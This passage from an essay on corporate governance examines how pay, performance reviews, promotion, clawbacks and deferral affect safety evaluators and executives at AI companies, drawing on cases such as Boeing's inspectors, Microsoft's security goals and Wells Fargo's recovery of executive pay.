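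Other people may also get the credit for an evaluator's work. Engineers who fix a flaw can point to the fix, and a researcher who publishes a new testing method can point to the paper. An evaluator whose finding must stay confidential, perhaps because it explains how to misuse the AI model, has neither. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which employees shift effort away from work the company can't measure, therefore applies to ratings as well as bonuses.

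*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes ethics work inside technology companies, based on interviews with 25 people. Most were current or former ethics staff who checked AI products for problems such as unfair treatment of some groups. Their coworkers mostly liked the idea of this work, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted recommendations that might delay a launch. Companies tended to evaluate people on a few central metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, so an employee who held up a product to look into an ethical problem risked missing a promotion.

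Some ethics staff tried to express their results in the same terms. An intern whom the researchers call James worked on a team that wanted to add friction to a company's AI products to make them more responsible. To persuade the company, the team had to show that leaving out the friction would lose more money than adding it. James never saw evidence that strong during the internship, and without it the company's default was to keep pursuing engagement. Others presented every problem as a matter of product quality and avoided the word "ethics". That can work for a flaw that customers would notice, but it helps little with a dangerous capability that some customers would pay for, such as skill at breaking into computer networks.

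Frequent reorganizations made things worse. James had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues emphasize the lost knowledge and working relationships, but a reorganization can also remove the one manager who remembers what an evaluator prevented and could argue for a promotion. The members of the Superalignment team may well have had this problem after OpenAI reassigned them in 2024.

Rank mattered too. An interviewee called Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company and left because he expected to be the one who had to stop a launch at the last moment. He felt he had no protection and said people in this position are often too junior to make such decisions. Many interviewees thought these pressures fell hardest on staff from marginalized groups.

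The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of the others declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated may have been too afraid to talk. Most of the interviewees worked on fairness rather than catastrophic risk. Most also had less formal backing than an evaluator at a frontier developer, who can point to a published safety framework that requires certain tests.

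### How managers rate people who challenge them

Managers may also react badly to a warning because it is a criticism. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarizes Burris's three studies.

The first study used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. People who spoke up in challenging ways were more often rated as poor performers, while those who spoke up supportively got better ratings. This could have happened because weak performers complain more, so in the second study 45 business students and professionals played a manager and read about a fictional employee who spoke up in one way or the other. They judged the challenging employee to be less loyal, more threatening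 and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the employee's ideas. Because the employee was fictional, a real difference in ability could not explain the result. The third study found a similar pattern among 51 teams of undergraduates running an imaginary chain of bookstores.

Burris (2022) acknowledges studies with the opposite result, in which employees who spoke up got higher ratings, apparently because supervisors rewarded them for being helpful. The difference between challenging and supportive voice may explain some of this disagreement.

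If managers give lower ratings to employees who challenge them, as Burris's restaurant evidence suggests, safety staff are at a disadvantage, because reporting an important finding usually means challenging a manager's plan. Suppose two evaluators are equally careful, but one tests a safe model and the other a dangerous one. The first confirms that the launch can go ahead, while the second has to tell a manager that the plan is wrong. On Burris's evidence, the second can expect a lower rating. The effect may be weaker at an AI company than in a restaurant, because challenging people is part of an evaluator's job and the manager should expect it. It would still be safer for someone other than the challenged manager to write the review.

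### Safety work as a stepping stone

An ambitious evaluator may care more about the next job than about this year's rating. Landier and colleagues worried about a risk manager who hopes to move to the trading floor. Internal audit, whose staff check the company's own controls and report to the board, offers some evidence on the effects of such hopes. According to a professional report cited in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015), most Fortune 500 companies systematically rotate staff from internal audit into operational management.

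Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of board audit committees about rotating internal auditors, then tested their ideas on company data. Companies that did this had significantly lower financial reporting quality than companies that did not.

Auditors may have gone easy on their future bosses, but rotation also means that many auditors are beginners, which could make audits worse even if none of them held back. The causation could also run the other way, since a company with a weak audit department may be able to recruit auditors only by promising them a later move out of the department.

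The same researchers found that three safeguards could reduce the damage: consistent leadership or supervision of the audit department, oversight by the board's audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. An AI company could copy the first two fairly easily, for example by appointing a head of evaluations who plans to stay and having a board committee review who moves where. Management direction is a less comfortable remedy because safety staff often need to question managers' plans.

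Sometimes the head of internal audit is also on rotation. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists advice from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate this person and check closely how thoroughly the department audits the area the person came from and expects to return to. If possible, the head of audit should also report to someone outside that area. At an AI company, directors could check whether a head of evaluations who used to build coding models tests those models as hard as the others.

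Banning such moves altogether would be a mistake. People who leave safety work for product teams take useful knowledge with them, and fewer good researchers would join a safety team if they could never leave it. A company could reasonably make evaluators wait before joining a team whose model they have assessed, but this may be impractical if the company has one main model that they have all assessed. It could instead require evaluators to disclose any talks about a job with a product team, and have a colleague take over their work on that team's model as soon as the talks begin.

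### Boeing's in-house inspectors

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees, whose salaries Boeing pays, inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. A 2020 law, passed after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, ordered an expert panel to examine the arrangement. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

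By then Boeing had moved these employees into a separate organization within its safety office. The panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but said that some remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough ranking helps determine whom the company lays off first.

Every year, Boeing audited how well each engineer had done their work for the regulator, and the engineer's company supervisor, who controlled their pay and career path, took part. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but had little or no contact with them and kept reporting to the old ones. Managers with power over ratings and promotions could also end up investigating safety reports from their own part of the company. Some inspectors described changes in how their leaders treated them, or new assignments they had not asked for.

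The panel identified opportunities for retaliation and collected examples, but did not count how often it happened. The panel also asked for figures that might have shown the company's reforms were working, but Boeing provided none.

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days, according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) followed in September, when the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each. One recommendation was that Boeing and the FAA consider removing supervisors from the annual audit. Accepting it does not improve an inspector's position until someone other than the supervisor fills in the form.

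Safety staff at AI companies are in a weaker position than Boeing's inspectors. They do not act for a regulator, and they have no equivalent of the federal law against interfering with the inspectors' duties. If an AI company moves its evaluators to a new department to make them more independent, the board should check after a year who set their raises and ranked them for layoffs.

### Microsoft and security in every review

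Security work has the same credit problem as AI safety. After a series of breaches, Microsoft promised in *Security above all else* (May 2024) to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress toward security goals. That summer it made security a "core priority" that all employees discuss with their managers, generally two or three times a year, according to GeekWire. The memo announcing this, reproduced in Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*, tells staff to put security first whenever it conflicts with something else. Microsoft did not specify how much the change would affect employees' bonuses.

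This is probably the closest precedent in the technology industry. Its main advantage is that security is no longer only one department's responsibility. If an engineer's own review covers security, a warning from the security team is some help to the engineer, even if it is also a nuisance.

The amounts are clearer for executives. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reported the company's plan to tie a third of the individual-performance part of its executives' bonuses to a board committee's review of their security work, with advice from an independent outsider. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus, and the directors scored him at 140% of the target, out of a possible 200%.

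Microsoft's chief executive had a target bonus of $7.5 million. The part tied to security was worth $750,000 at target and paid $1.05 million. His $50 million target stock award depended on revenue growth in cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox, adjusted for how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. Security therefore made up only about 1.25% of his $60 million target pay, including salary. A chief executive may care about a poor score for other reasons, such as embarrassment, but the money alone would hardly persuade anyone to delay an important product.

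The score may also reflect effort more than results. The directors justified it by citing progress on all six parts of the company's security program, but most of their examples were of effort. Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the program, worked with governments and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. Customers could not tell from these examples whether they were any less likely to be hacked. Security did get the lowest of Nadella's three operational scores, so the directors were not simply awarding the maximum.

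The published results for ordinary employees are similar. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that every employee now had the security priority in their review and that 50,000 had taken part in the company's security academy. These figures measure participation, like the completion rates that Soltes criticized as a measure of compliance training. They show that Microsoft carried out the plan, but not that it prevented breaches.

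Revenue is much easier to score than security, because anyone can read a fall in revenue off the accounts, while a committee has to decide how much a security failure should affect pay. Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million in 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue had reduced Nadella's cash bonus.

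An AI company could easily copy the universal review item, but employees would soon fill it in with a stock sentence unless it covered specific actions. A product manager's review might cover whether evaluators got access to the model on the agreed date and whether the manager answered their findings in writing before launch.

### Scoring people who raise alarms

Safety staff need a different kind of review because their main job is to raise concerns, and most of those turn out to be mistaken. Suppose an evaluator raises 20 concerns in a year and 4 prove serious. If the company scores people on the share confirmed, the evaluator gets a poor score of 20%, and the simplest way to improve it is to keep quiet about anything uncertain.

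The table compares this evaluator with two others who tested the same models, which had 4 serious problems in total. It uses invented costs of $50,000 for checking a concern and $5 million for missing a serious problem. The second figure is very low for a catastrophe.

| Evaluator | Concerns raised | Proved serious | Share confirmed | Serious problems missed | Cost of checks and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
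| Vigilant | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 | $1 million |
| Timid | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2 | $10.15 million |
| Indiscriminate | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0 | $10 million |

Rating evaluators by the share of their warnings that are confirmed makes the timid evaluator look more than three times as good as the vigilant one, although the timid one costs the company ten times as much. Counting the cost of missed problems corrects this. It also puts the indiscriminate evaluator below the vigilant one, whereas a simple count of serious problems found would rate them equally.

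With these costs, a concern is worth raising whenever

chance that it is serious × $5 million > $50,000

which means whenever the chance is above 1%. An evaluator who follows this rule will usually be wrong, just as a doctor who sends suspicious lumps for a biopsy will usually find that they are harmless.

The company can ask evaluators to state a probability with each concern, rather than just a yes or no, so that reviewers can check how well the probabilities match what happened. A common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the problem was serious, 0 if not), squares it and averages the results. Lower is better. If 4 of 20 concerns proved serious, an evaluator who gave each a 20% chance would score 0.16, while one who gave each a 90% chance would score 0.65. Evaluators can expect the best score by stating what they believe,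 which discourages both exaggeration and understatement. But the score should not decide a promotion by itself, because someone who raises only obvious problems can also get an excellent score.

Luck matters a lot with numbers this small. If each of the 20 concerns has a 20% chance of being serious, the number confirmed will fall between 2 and 6 about 84% of the time. Two equally good evaluators could easily have confirmation rates of 10% and 30% in the same year.

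Reviewers should give more weight to an evaluator's reasoning than to the outcome. They could read the evaluator's original memo before learning how the matter turned out, since a concern about a model that proved harmless tends to look foolish in hindsight. A good memo would describe the evidence accurately, consider innocent explanations and suggest the easiest test that could settle the question.

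Missed problems are harder to score because somebody has to find them first. The company can plant problems for evaluators to find, have a second team repeat a sample of the tests, and review past evaluations after an incident. Under most review systems, only speaking up puts an evaluator's career at risk. These checks won't catch everything, but they add at least some risk to staying silent.

### Rules for promotion

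Safety staff need a career ladder that reaches senior rank, with pay to match, so that they don't have to run a product team to get ahead. This would have helped with Dave's complaint that he was too junior to stop a launch. In the study of executive lawyers, making a lawyer a top executive also seems to have reduced breaches. The risk of a separate ladder is that senior safety staff end up with high titles but little influence, and don't know what the product teams are doing. Temporary postings to those teams would help, as would giving each grade a definite role in decisions, such as a seat at launch meetings.

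People from outside the product line should decide safety staff's ratings, promotions and the order of any layoffs. A panel might consist of two senior safety staff from other teams and a researcher with no stake in the launch. Product managers will rightly object that such a panel never sees the daily work, and a safety evaluator who is slow, careless or impossible to work with does real damage. Product managers should therefore be able to submit comments on specific facts, such as a report that arrived two weeks late, but not an overall score. For 200 safety staff, three reviewers spending four hours on each person would need 2,400 hours a year, only a little more than one full-time job.

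The panel should also give credit for well-argued concerns that proved wrong. This could encourage people, especially good writers, to submit polished memos about very unlikely dangers. The panel could limit this by letting each candidate submit only three concerns a year, including at least one that proved mistaken. Each candidate would also describe one concern they decided not to raise and explain why, which would show whether they can tell a weak concern from a strong one.

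Managers' own promotions should depend partly on how they handled concerns. The promotion panel should pick a few cases at random and read the files to see how quickly the manager answered, whether the reasons were sound and how the person who raised the concern has fared since. This is better than counting concerns, because a manager who is marked down when the team raises many will discourage them, and one who is rewarded for accepting many will give in to weak ones and waste everyone's time. A manager who rejected a concern for good reasons should get full credit. Many managers will handle only one or two serious concerns a year, so the panel should look at several years together before it holds a bad case against anyone.

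## Clawbacks, deferred pay and safety targets for executives

A promotion panel has little influence over a chief executive, who has no higher job to seek. The executives who can overrule safety staff also tend to gain the most from a launch, through bonuses and large shareholdings. A company can make some of that pay depend on how they handled safety warnings, even if the facts come out years later.

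Suppose an executive earns a $1 million bonus for a year in which the company launched a successful model. The company pays $400,000 at once and defers the other $600,000, which it will pay in four equal yearly installments. After the second installment, an investigation into an incident finds that the executive hid a warning from the board. The company can cancel the last two installments, worth $300,000, which is called malus. It can recover the $700,000 it has already paid only through a clawback, requiring the executive to return the money.

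Malus is much easier to carry out than a clawback because the company still has the money, and an executive who wants it would have to sue. With a clawback, the company has to sue, and the executive may have spent the money. But malus works only on pay the company still holds. If the incident had surfaced after the fourth installment, the company could not have used malus to withhold any of the $1 million.

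### What Wells Fargo recovered

The fraudulent accounts scandal at Wells Fargo led to one of the largest recoveries of executive pay in American banking. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure on branch staff in December 2013. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years, but its top executives kept their pay until September 2016, when regulators fined the bank $185 million and senators questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, at a public hearing. A week later, the board canceled $41 million of Stumpf's unvested shares and $19 million of Carrie Tolstedt's, who had run the branch network.

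In April 2017, after an investigation that traced the misconduct back to at least 2002, Wells Fargo's board canceled $47.3 million of Tolstedt's stock options and clawed back $28 million already paid to Stumpf. The two executives lost about $135 million in total, of which only the $28 million, about a fifth, was a clawback. The rest was pay they had not yet cashed in. The board could cancel so much of it because the bank paid its executives largely in shares and options that took years to pay out.

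The board also cut other executives' pay, for a total of more than $180 million by the bank's count. The cuts were large, but they came almost three years after the newspaper report, and even longer after employees first called the hotline. An executive watching this would have learned that the board takes pay back once a scandal is on television. That gives executives a reason to prevent scandals, but they would have a stronger reason to listen to warnings if the board applied a clawback rule whether or not the public was angry.

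### What clawbacks did to company accounts

Better statistical evidence comes from accounting. In the mid-2000s, some American companies began to adopt clawbacks voluntarily, so researchers could compare them with companies that did not. The typical policy let the board recover executives' bonuses that had been based on false accounts, usually only if there had been misconduct.

*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studied 343 companies that adopted a clawback and 1,840 that did not, between 2000 and 2009. Companies that adopted one later had to correct 11.9% of the annual accounts they had issued before adoption and 1.3% of those they issued afterward.

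That comparison exaggerates the effect. Misstatements took about 15 months on average to discover, so the most recent accounts always look cleaner than they are. The researchers repeated the analysis without the last year and reached the same conclusion. They also matched 254 adopters with similar companies that had no clawback, and gave each match an imaginary adoption date. The rate of corrections fell by about 6 percentage points at the matched companies, and by about 6 points more at the adopters. So roughly half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, but the other half is still a large effect.

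deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also compared adopters with similar companies and also found fewer misstatements, along with signs that investors put more trust in the adopters' reported profits. Velte, who reviewed the wider literature, found that many studies agree, but that the benefit may depend on other things, such as who sits on the board.

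All of these studies count corrections, and a company corrects its accounts only when somebody finds the error and the company admits it. A clawback gives the people who would have to admit the error a personal reason not to. *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?* (Pyzoha, 2015) tested this in an experiment where chief financial officers, controllers and treasurers decided whether to agree to a correction that would cost them part of their own pay. When the outside auditor was weak, those with more of their pay in incentives were less willing to agree. A stronger auditor reduced this effect. Some of the fall in corrections may therefore be due to less honest reporting rather than fewer errors. A frontier developer that lets its executives decide whether a safety breach has occurred would have the same problem.

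Executives can also switch to manipulation that the clawback does not cover. A manager who needs higher profits this year can bend the accounting, for example by being optimistic about which customers will pay, or can cut spending on things like research, which raises profits now but hurts the company later. Cutting research is legal and requires no correction to the accounts, so it never triggers a clawback.

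In a later paper, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), Chan, Chen and colleagues looked for this shift in 236 matched pairs of companies. Among companies whose accounting was making profits look better than they were, those that adopted clawbacks reduced the distortion by about 2% of their assets. But adopters also cut spending on research, advertising and administration below the expected level, by about 2.4% of assets. The total amount of manipulation did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Adopters that made such cuts had better profits and share prices at first, but the gains had disappeared after three years.

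The shift occurred mainly at fast-growing companies and at those with many short-term investors, where executives are under the most pressure to hit a target. AI companies are growing very fast. If a developer clawed back pay only when executives skipped a test that its safety framework requires, executives might run every required test but cut the exploratory work that finds dangers no existing test covers.

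Many clawbacks have also rarely been used. Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020) found that companies corrected their accounts thousands of times between 2004 and 2019 but almost never took pay back from executives. They recovered pay more often when there was alleged misconduct, when the errors were severe and when the company already had a clawback policy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let the SEC recover bonuses from chief executives and finance chiefs after misconduct, but the SEC did not use it against an executive it had accused of nothing else until July 2009, according to Chan and colleagues (2012).

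When a company does try to claw back pay, the sums can be large and the process unpleasant. In 2019 the car rental company Hertz sued its former chief executive, finance chief and general counsel for about $70 million, according to Strategic Finance's *Clawback provisions for executive compensation*. A board that dislikes the idea of suing former colleagues will probably find reasons not to use a clawback.

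### How deferral changes the risks people take

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries blamed bonuses that paid bankers immediately for bets that went wrong later. Deferral and malus (reducing or cancelling deferred pay before it is paid out) were supposed to make bankers care about how their bets turned out in later years.

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) compared three bonus schemes in a laboratory. Participants first invested an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of the schemes and asked them to invest for an imaginary bank. One group received a bonus proportional to the return. A second received the same bonus up to a cap. The third received the bonus only if the investment did not fail in the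 following period, a simple form of malus.

People with the plain bonus took more risk than they had with their own money. The malus group chose high-risk investments less often than the plain bonus group, and malus did not reduce their effort. Only 7% of them skipped an optional task that could reveal better investments, compared with 9% of the plain bonus group and almost 20% of those with a capped bonus. But when participants were told that nobody would get a bonus without reaching a high target, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

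Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a second experiment with 253 participants and paid some of them according to how they did compared with their peers. This also made them take more risk and greatly weakened the effect of malus. People took less risk when their bonus depended on the whole team avoiding a loss.

The participants were playing for small amounts, so these results can't show how much an executive with millions at stake would change. An executive at a frontier developer whose reward depends on releasing a better model than a competitor's is on relative pay, even if the contract uses another term. For such executives, the results suggest that adding malus may achieve little if a large reward for beating competitors remains.

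Regulators also need to consider that a company may change other parts of its pay in response to a rule. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) starts from the fact that shareholders design bankers' contracts. If shareholders want risk, perhaps because they expect the government to rescue the bank, they can respond to a deferral rule by changing salaries or the size of bonuses. Deferring bonuses makes them more expensive, because people value money they will receive in four years less than money they receive today. The rule's effect depends on whether it adds more to the cost of rewarding recklessness or to the cost of rewarding care.

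An example with invented numbers shows how requiring banks to defer bonuses can backfire. Suppose a bank can get careful behavior by paying a $1 million salary and a $1 million bonus that the banker loses if the bank fails. It can get careless behavior for a $1.6 million salary and a $200,000 bonus. Care costs $200,000 more, and if it is worth $400,000 to shareholders, they will pay for it. Now suppose a regulator requires a long deferral, and bankers want $1.50 later for every $1 they would have received today. The careful contract rises to $2.5 million and the careless one to $1.9 million. Care now costs $600,000 more, so the shareholders stop paying for it.

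In a model by Hoffmann and colleagues, deferral reliably reduces risk only when the delay is moderate and employees have attractive offers elsewhere. The company then has to pay them well anyway, and deferral leaves more of that pay exposed if things go wrong. Very long delays always backfire in the model. Ieva Sakalauskaite and Qun Harris studied six large British banks and found some signs that deferral rules raised bankers' total pay, which supports the idea that delay costs companies money (summarized in Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?*).

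Executives and senior researchers at AI companies certainly have attractive offers elsewhere, so a moderate deferral should suit them. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, regard bad contracts as a symptom of what shareholders want, and would rather make shareholders bear more of the losses. If an AI company's owners want speed above all, they can pay for it in ways that no deferral rule covers.

### The rules that apply today

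SEC Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, requires almost every company listed on an American exchange to have a clawback policy. If the company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonus from the previous three financial years that executives would not have earned on the correct figures, even if no one was at fault. It may not insure or reimburse them for the loss. The rule covers only pay that depends on financial results, including the share price, so it excludes salary and shares that vest with time alone.

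The SEC has been moving to loosen its other rules on executive pay. In May 2026, it proposed lighter disclosure for the roughly 81% of public companies outside its largest category, according to LexBlog. The CHRO Association's *SEC's proxy overhaul comes in waves* reported that a second proposal, to simplify disclosure for all companies, was due in the fall. Both proposals concern disclosure rather than the duty to recover pay, but less disclosure would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a company uses its clawback.

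To encourage clawbacks, *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) lets a company that settles a criminal case reduce its fine by the amount it recovers from wrongdoers, or from supervisors who knew of the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. If the company tries in good faith and fails, its fine may still be reduced by up to a quarter of the amount it sought. Every company that settles must also build compliance into its bonus system.

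Halfway through the three-year pilot, the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note* reported that 16 companies had accepted the bonus requirement and three had reduced their fines. All three, the chemical company Albemarle, the software company SAP and the Canadian bank TD, had withheld pay they still owed rather than clawing back bonuses already paid. Companies told the department that clawbacks were slow and could cost more in legal fees than they recovered, especially in countries where the law protects employees' pay even after a conviction. This matches Wells Fargo's experience and suggests that a company should rely mainly on deferral and malus and keep clawbacks for cases where too little unpaid compensation remains to withhold.

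The Department of Justice's pilot was due to end in March 2026, and it is unclear whether it continues. That month, the department replaced its divisions' separate enforcement policies with a single one, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), but the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page still lists the pilot alongside the new policy. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that prosecutors still expect a company to discipline those responsible, so a company that recovers pay can at least cite the recovery as evidence that it has dealt with the problem.

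Britain has the most detailed rules, which apply to bank staff whose decisions can put the bank at risk. Until recently, senior managers had to wait up to seven years to receive their full bonus. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and PRA joint policy reform for banks* (2025), regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone in October 2025 and raised the threshold for deferring 60% instead of 40% from £500,000 to £660,000. Banks can still recover pay for five years, or seven for senior managers, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers' bonuses*.

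The same reform tied pay more closely to supervision. A&O Shearman's *UK bankers' remuneration reform* explains that banks must now consider cutting the pay of senior staff who could reasonably be held responsible for a risk failure in an area they manage, even if they did not cause it. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* describes the aim as tying bonuses to risk-management failures as well as successes. The UK rule is closer to what an AI company needs than the American one, because a bank can cut pay for a failure of oversight without finding an error in the accounts.

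| Rule | Trigger | Whose pay | How far back | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 10D-1 | The company corrects its accounts, with or without fault | Current and former executive officers of listed companies | Three financial years | In force |
| Justice Department pilot | A crime; the company chooses whether to recover pay | Wrongdoers, and supervisors who knew or ignored it | No fixed limit | Due to end in March 2026; extension unclear |
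| British bank rules | Misconduct or a failure of risk management | Senior managers and other staff who take large risks | Five years, or seven for senior managers | In force, with shorter deferral since October 2025 |

### Bonuses that depend on safety numbers

A company can pay executives for good safety results instead of taking pay away after a failure. Microsoft does something like this for security. Heavy industry has done it for decades, usually basing the pay on injury counts, and its experience is a good reason for caution.

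A $50,000 bonus for keeping recorded injuries below ten gives a manager a strong reason to prevent the tenth injury, as intended, but also to keep it from being counted. It is often easier to persuade the injured worker to call it a minor strain, or to come in and sit at a desk so that it doesn't count as lost time. If the whole crew shares the bonus, coworkers may try to persuade the worker too.

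Many injuries go unrecorded even without a bonus for low injury rates. In a study published in 2008, Tahira Probst and two colleagues asked 1,390 construction workers at 38 companies about their injuries and compared the answers with official records. Companies that workers rated well for safety had failed to record 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 81% at companies rated poorly. The study did not test bonuses. In 2012, the U.S. Government Accountability Office found very little research on how bonuses affect reporting, although experts it consulted thought that rewards for low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. The effect is plausible and consistent with what is known about rewarding people for low numbers that they report themselves, but nobody has measured it well.

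Accurately reported safety figures can also be misleading. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, although three workers died there that year. Half of the refinery's bonus plan depended on costs and a tenth on safety, which was measured only by the injury rate.

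Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. A refinery can reduce those with handrails and gloves while its pressure vessels and alarms decay. At Texas City, managers who looked at the number in their bonus plan had reason to believe that safety was improving. Something similar happened at the drilling company Transocean, whose Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The following year, the company told shareholders that, judged by its statistics, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and it paid executives part of their safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

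An AI company that paid executives for having few safety incidents would create two problems. Staff would argue over whether a model's strange behavior counted as an incident, and those who argued that it did would be costing their superiors money. The incidents common enough to count, such as a chatbot giving a rude or mildly harmful answer, also reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a board that saw the count fall might feel reassured about that risk too.

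If a company ties bonuses to safety at all, it should reward things that executives control and someone else can verify, such as whether evaluators had all the time the safety framework promised them before each launch and whether planted warnings reached the board. People whose own bonuses don't depend on the answer should do the checking. A simple condition may work better than a score. For example, no executive would get a launch bonus for a model released without a required test. Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that people in teams took less risk when one failure cost everyone the bonus, which gives this a little support. But a shared condition also gives everyone a reason to hide the failure, so the company should use it only where a missing test would show up in records that executives can't edit.

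### A clawback for an AI company

No frontier developer appears to have published a rule for canceling or recovering executives' pay for safety reasons. Rule 10D-1 requires Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the newly listed Anthropic to have a clawback policy. But under that rule, an executive who hid a dangerous test result would keep their pay unless the company's accounts were also wrong. A safety clawback would have to be a separate policy, written into executives' contracts before they receive the pay.

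The most important choice in designing a clawback is what triggers it. Serious accidents are too rare and depend too much on luck for actual harm to be a good trigger. Suppose 100 executives at different companies each suppress a sound warning, which raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 3%. A clawback that requires harm would apply to about three of them, including one whose accident would probably have happened anyway. The other 97 would keep their pay and conclude that they had been right. If companies instead recover pay for the suppression itself, and their audits find 30% of such cases, the clawback would apply to 30 executives.

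The clawback policy should have two triggers, and both should apply whether or not anyone is hurt. One is a serious breach of the safety framework, such as releasing a model without a required test. The other is suppressing a warning, which the policy should define narrowly as altering a safety finding, withholding it from someone entitled to see it, or punishing the person who made it. Overruling a warning should not count if the executive gives reasons in writing and passes the warning on. Otherwise, executives would give in to weak objections to protect their pay.

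Executives will look for ways around both triggers. They may weaken the framework so that there is less to breach. The board can limit this by requiring its own approval for every change and applying changes only to models whose testing has not yet begun. Executives may also ask staff not to put warnings in writing. That is hard to do without leaving evidence if evaluators enter their findings in a log that executives can read but not change. Neither measure prevents the kind of shift that Chan and colleagues found in company accounts, so the company should also watch for falling spending on safety work that the framework doesn't require.

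The pay at risk, multiplied by the chance of losing it, also has to exceed what the executive gains by ignoring the warning. For the executive in the earlier example with $500 million in shares, preventing a delay was worth $25 million. If there is a one in five chance that the company later discovers the suppression and acts on it, the company would have to put more than $125 million at risk for money alone to deter the executive. A clawback that covered only a $1 million bonus would create an expected loss of just $200,000. So the policy has to cover share awards, including those that have vested and the proceeds of any the executive has sold.

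Clawbacks are hardest to apply to founders, because most of their shares are property they have held since the company began, not pay, and a board cannot claw back what it never granted. A founder could agree by contract to put some of those shares under the policy, which would be a convincing promise because it is costly, but nobody can force them to. For founders, a clawback's main effect may be the embarrassment of a committee publicly finding that they suppressed a warning.

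The British rules are a reasonable model for how long deferral and clawback should last. Four years of deferral would outlast several generations of AI models, and most safety failures should surface in that time. The theory gives a reason not to defer pay for much longer. The clawback can run for seven years, because it adds little cost unless the company uses it, and because lawsuits and former employees sometimes reveal what happened long afterward.

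The policy should cover everyone who can approve a launch or overrule a safety finding, and their supervisors if they knew or deliberately avoided knowing. It should not cover evaluators, because more deferred pay would give them more to lose by speaking up, and a manager could threaten to cancel it, much as OpenAI used vested equity to keep departing employees quiet. In its pilot, the Justice Department warned prosecutors that a company may be acting in bad faith if it tries to recover pay only from whistleblowers or people it suspects of cooperating with the government.

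Anyone who reports a breach before the company discovers it should be exempt from losing pay, even if they took part, unless they ordered it. The company wants a product manager who obeyed an order to skip a test to report it the next day, but the manager will stay silent if reporting costs a year's pay. If the exemption also covered the person who gave the order, that person could break the rules, collect the benefit and confess just before an audit. An early report could instead reduce their loss by perhaps half, which still gives them some reason to come forward.

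Non-executive directors should make the decision, with advice from an outside lawyer whom the chief executive didn't choose. Pyzoha's study of finance executives shows why people whose pay is at risk should not decide whether a breach occurred. Companies have long left clawbacks unused, which suggests that recovery should be the default. Once an investigation confirms a breach, the directors would have 90 days to recover the pay or publish their reasons for not doing so. During the investigation, the company should stop paying installments to the executives involved. Albemarle froze the bonuses of people it suspected of misconduct, so it never had to claw them back.

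Some executives will refuse such terms or ask for more money to accept them. A company can afford to pay somewhat more, as British banks apparently did. The more serious objection is that a board loyal to the chief executive will never find a breach, however well the policy defines one. A safety clawback works only if directors learn of a suppressed warning and are willing to act against the chief executive.

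## Who safety staff report to, and what reaches the board

The directors who would have to act against a chief executive usually have other jobs. They meet several times a year and learn most of what they know about the company from its executives. Whether they hear of a suppressed warning depends largely on who supervises the people who know about it.

### What a reporting line controls

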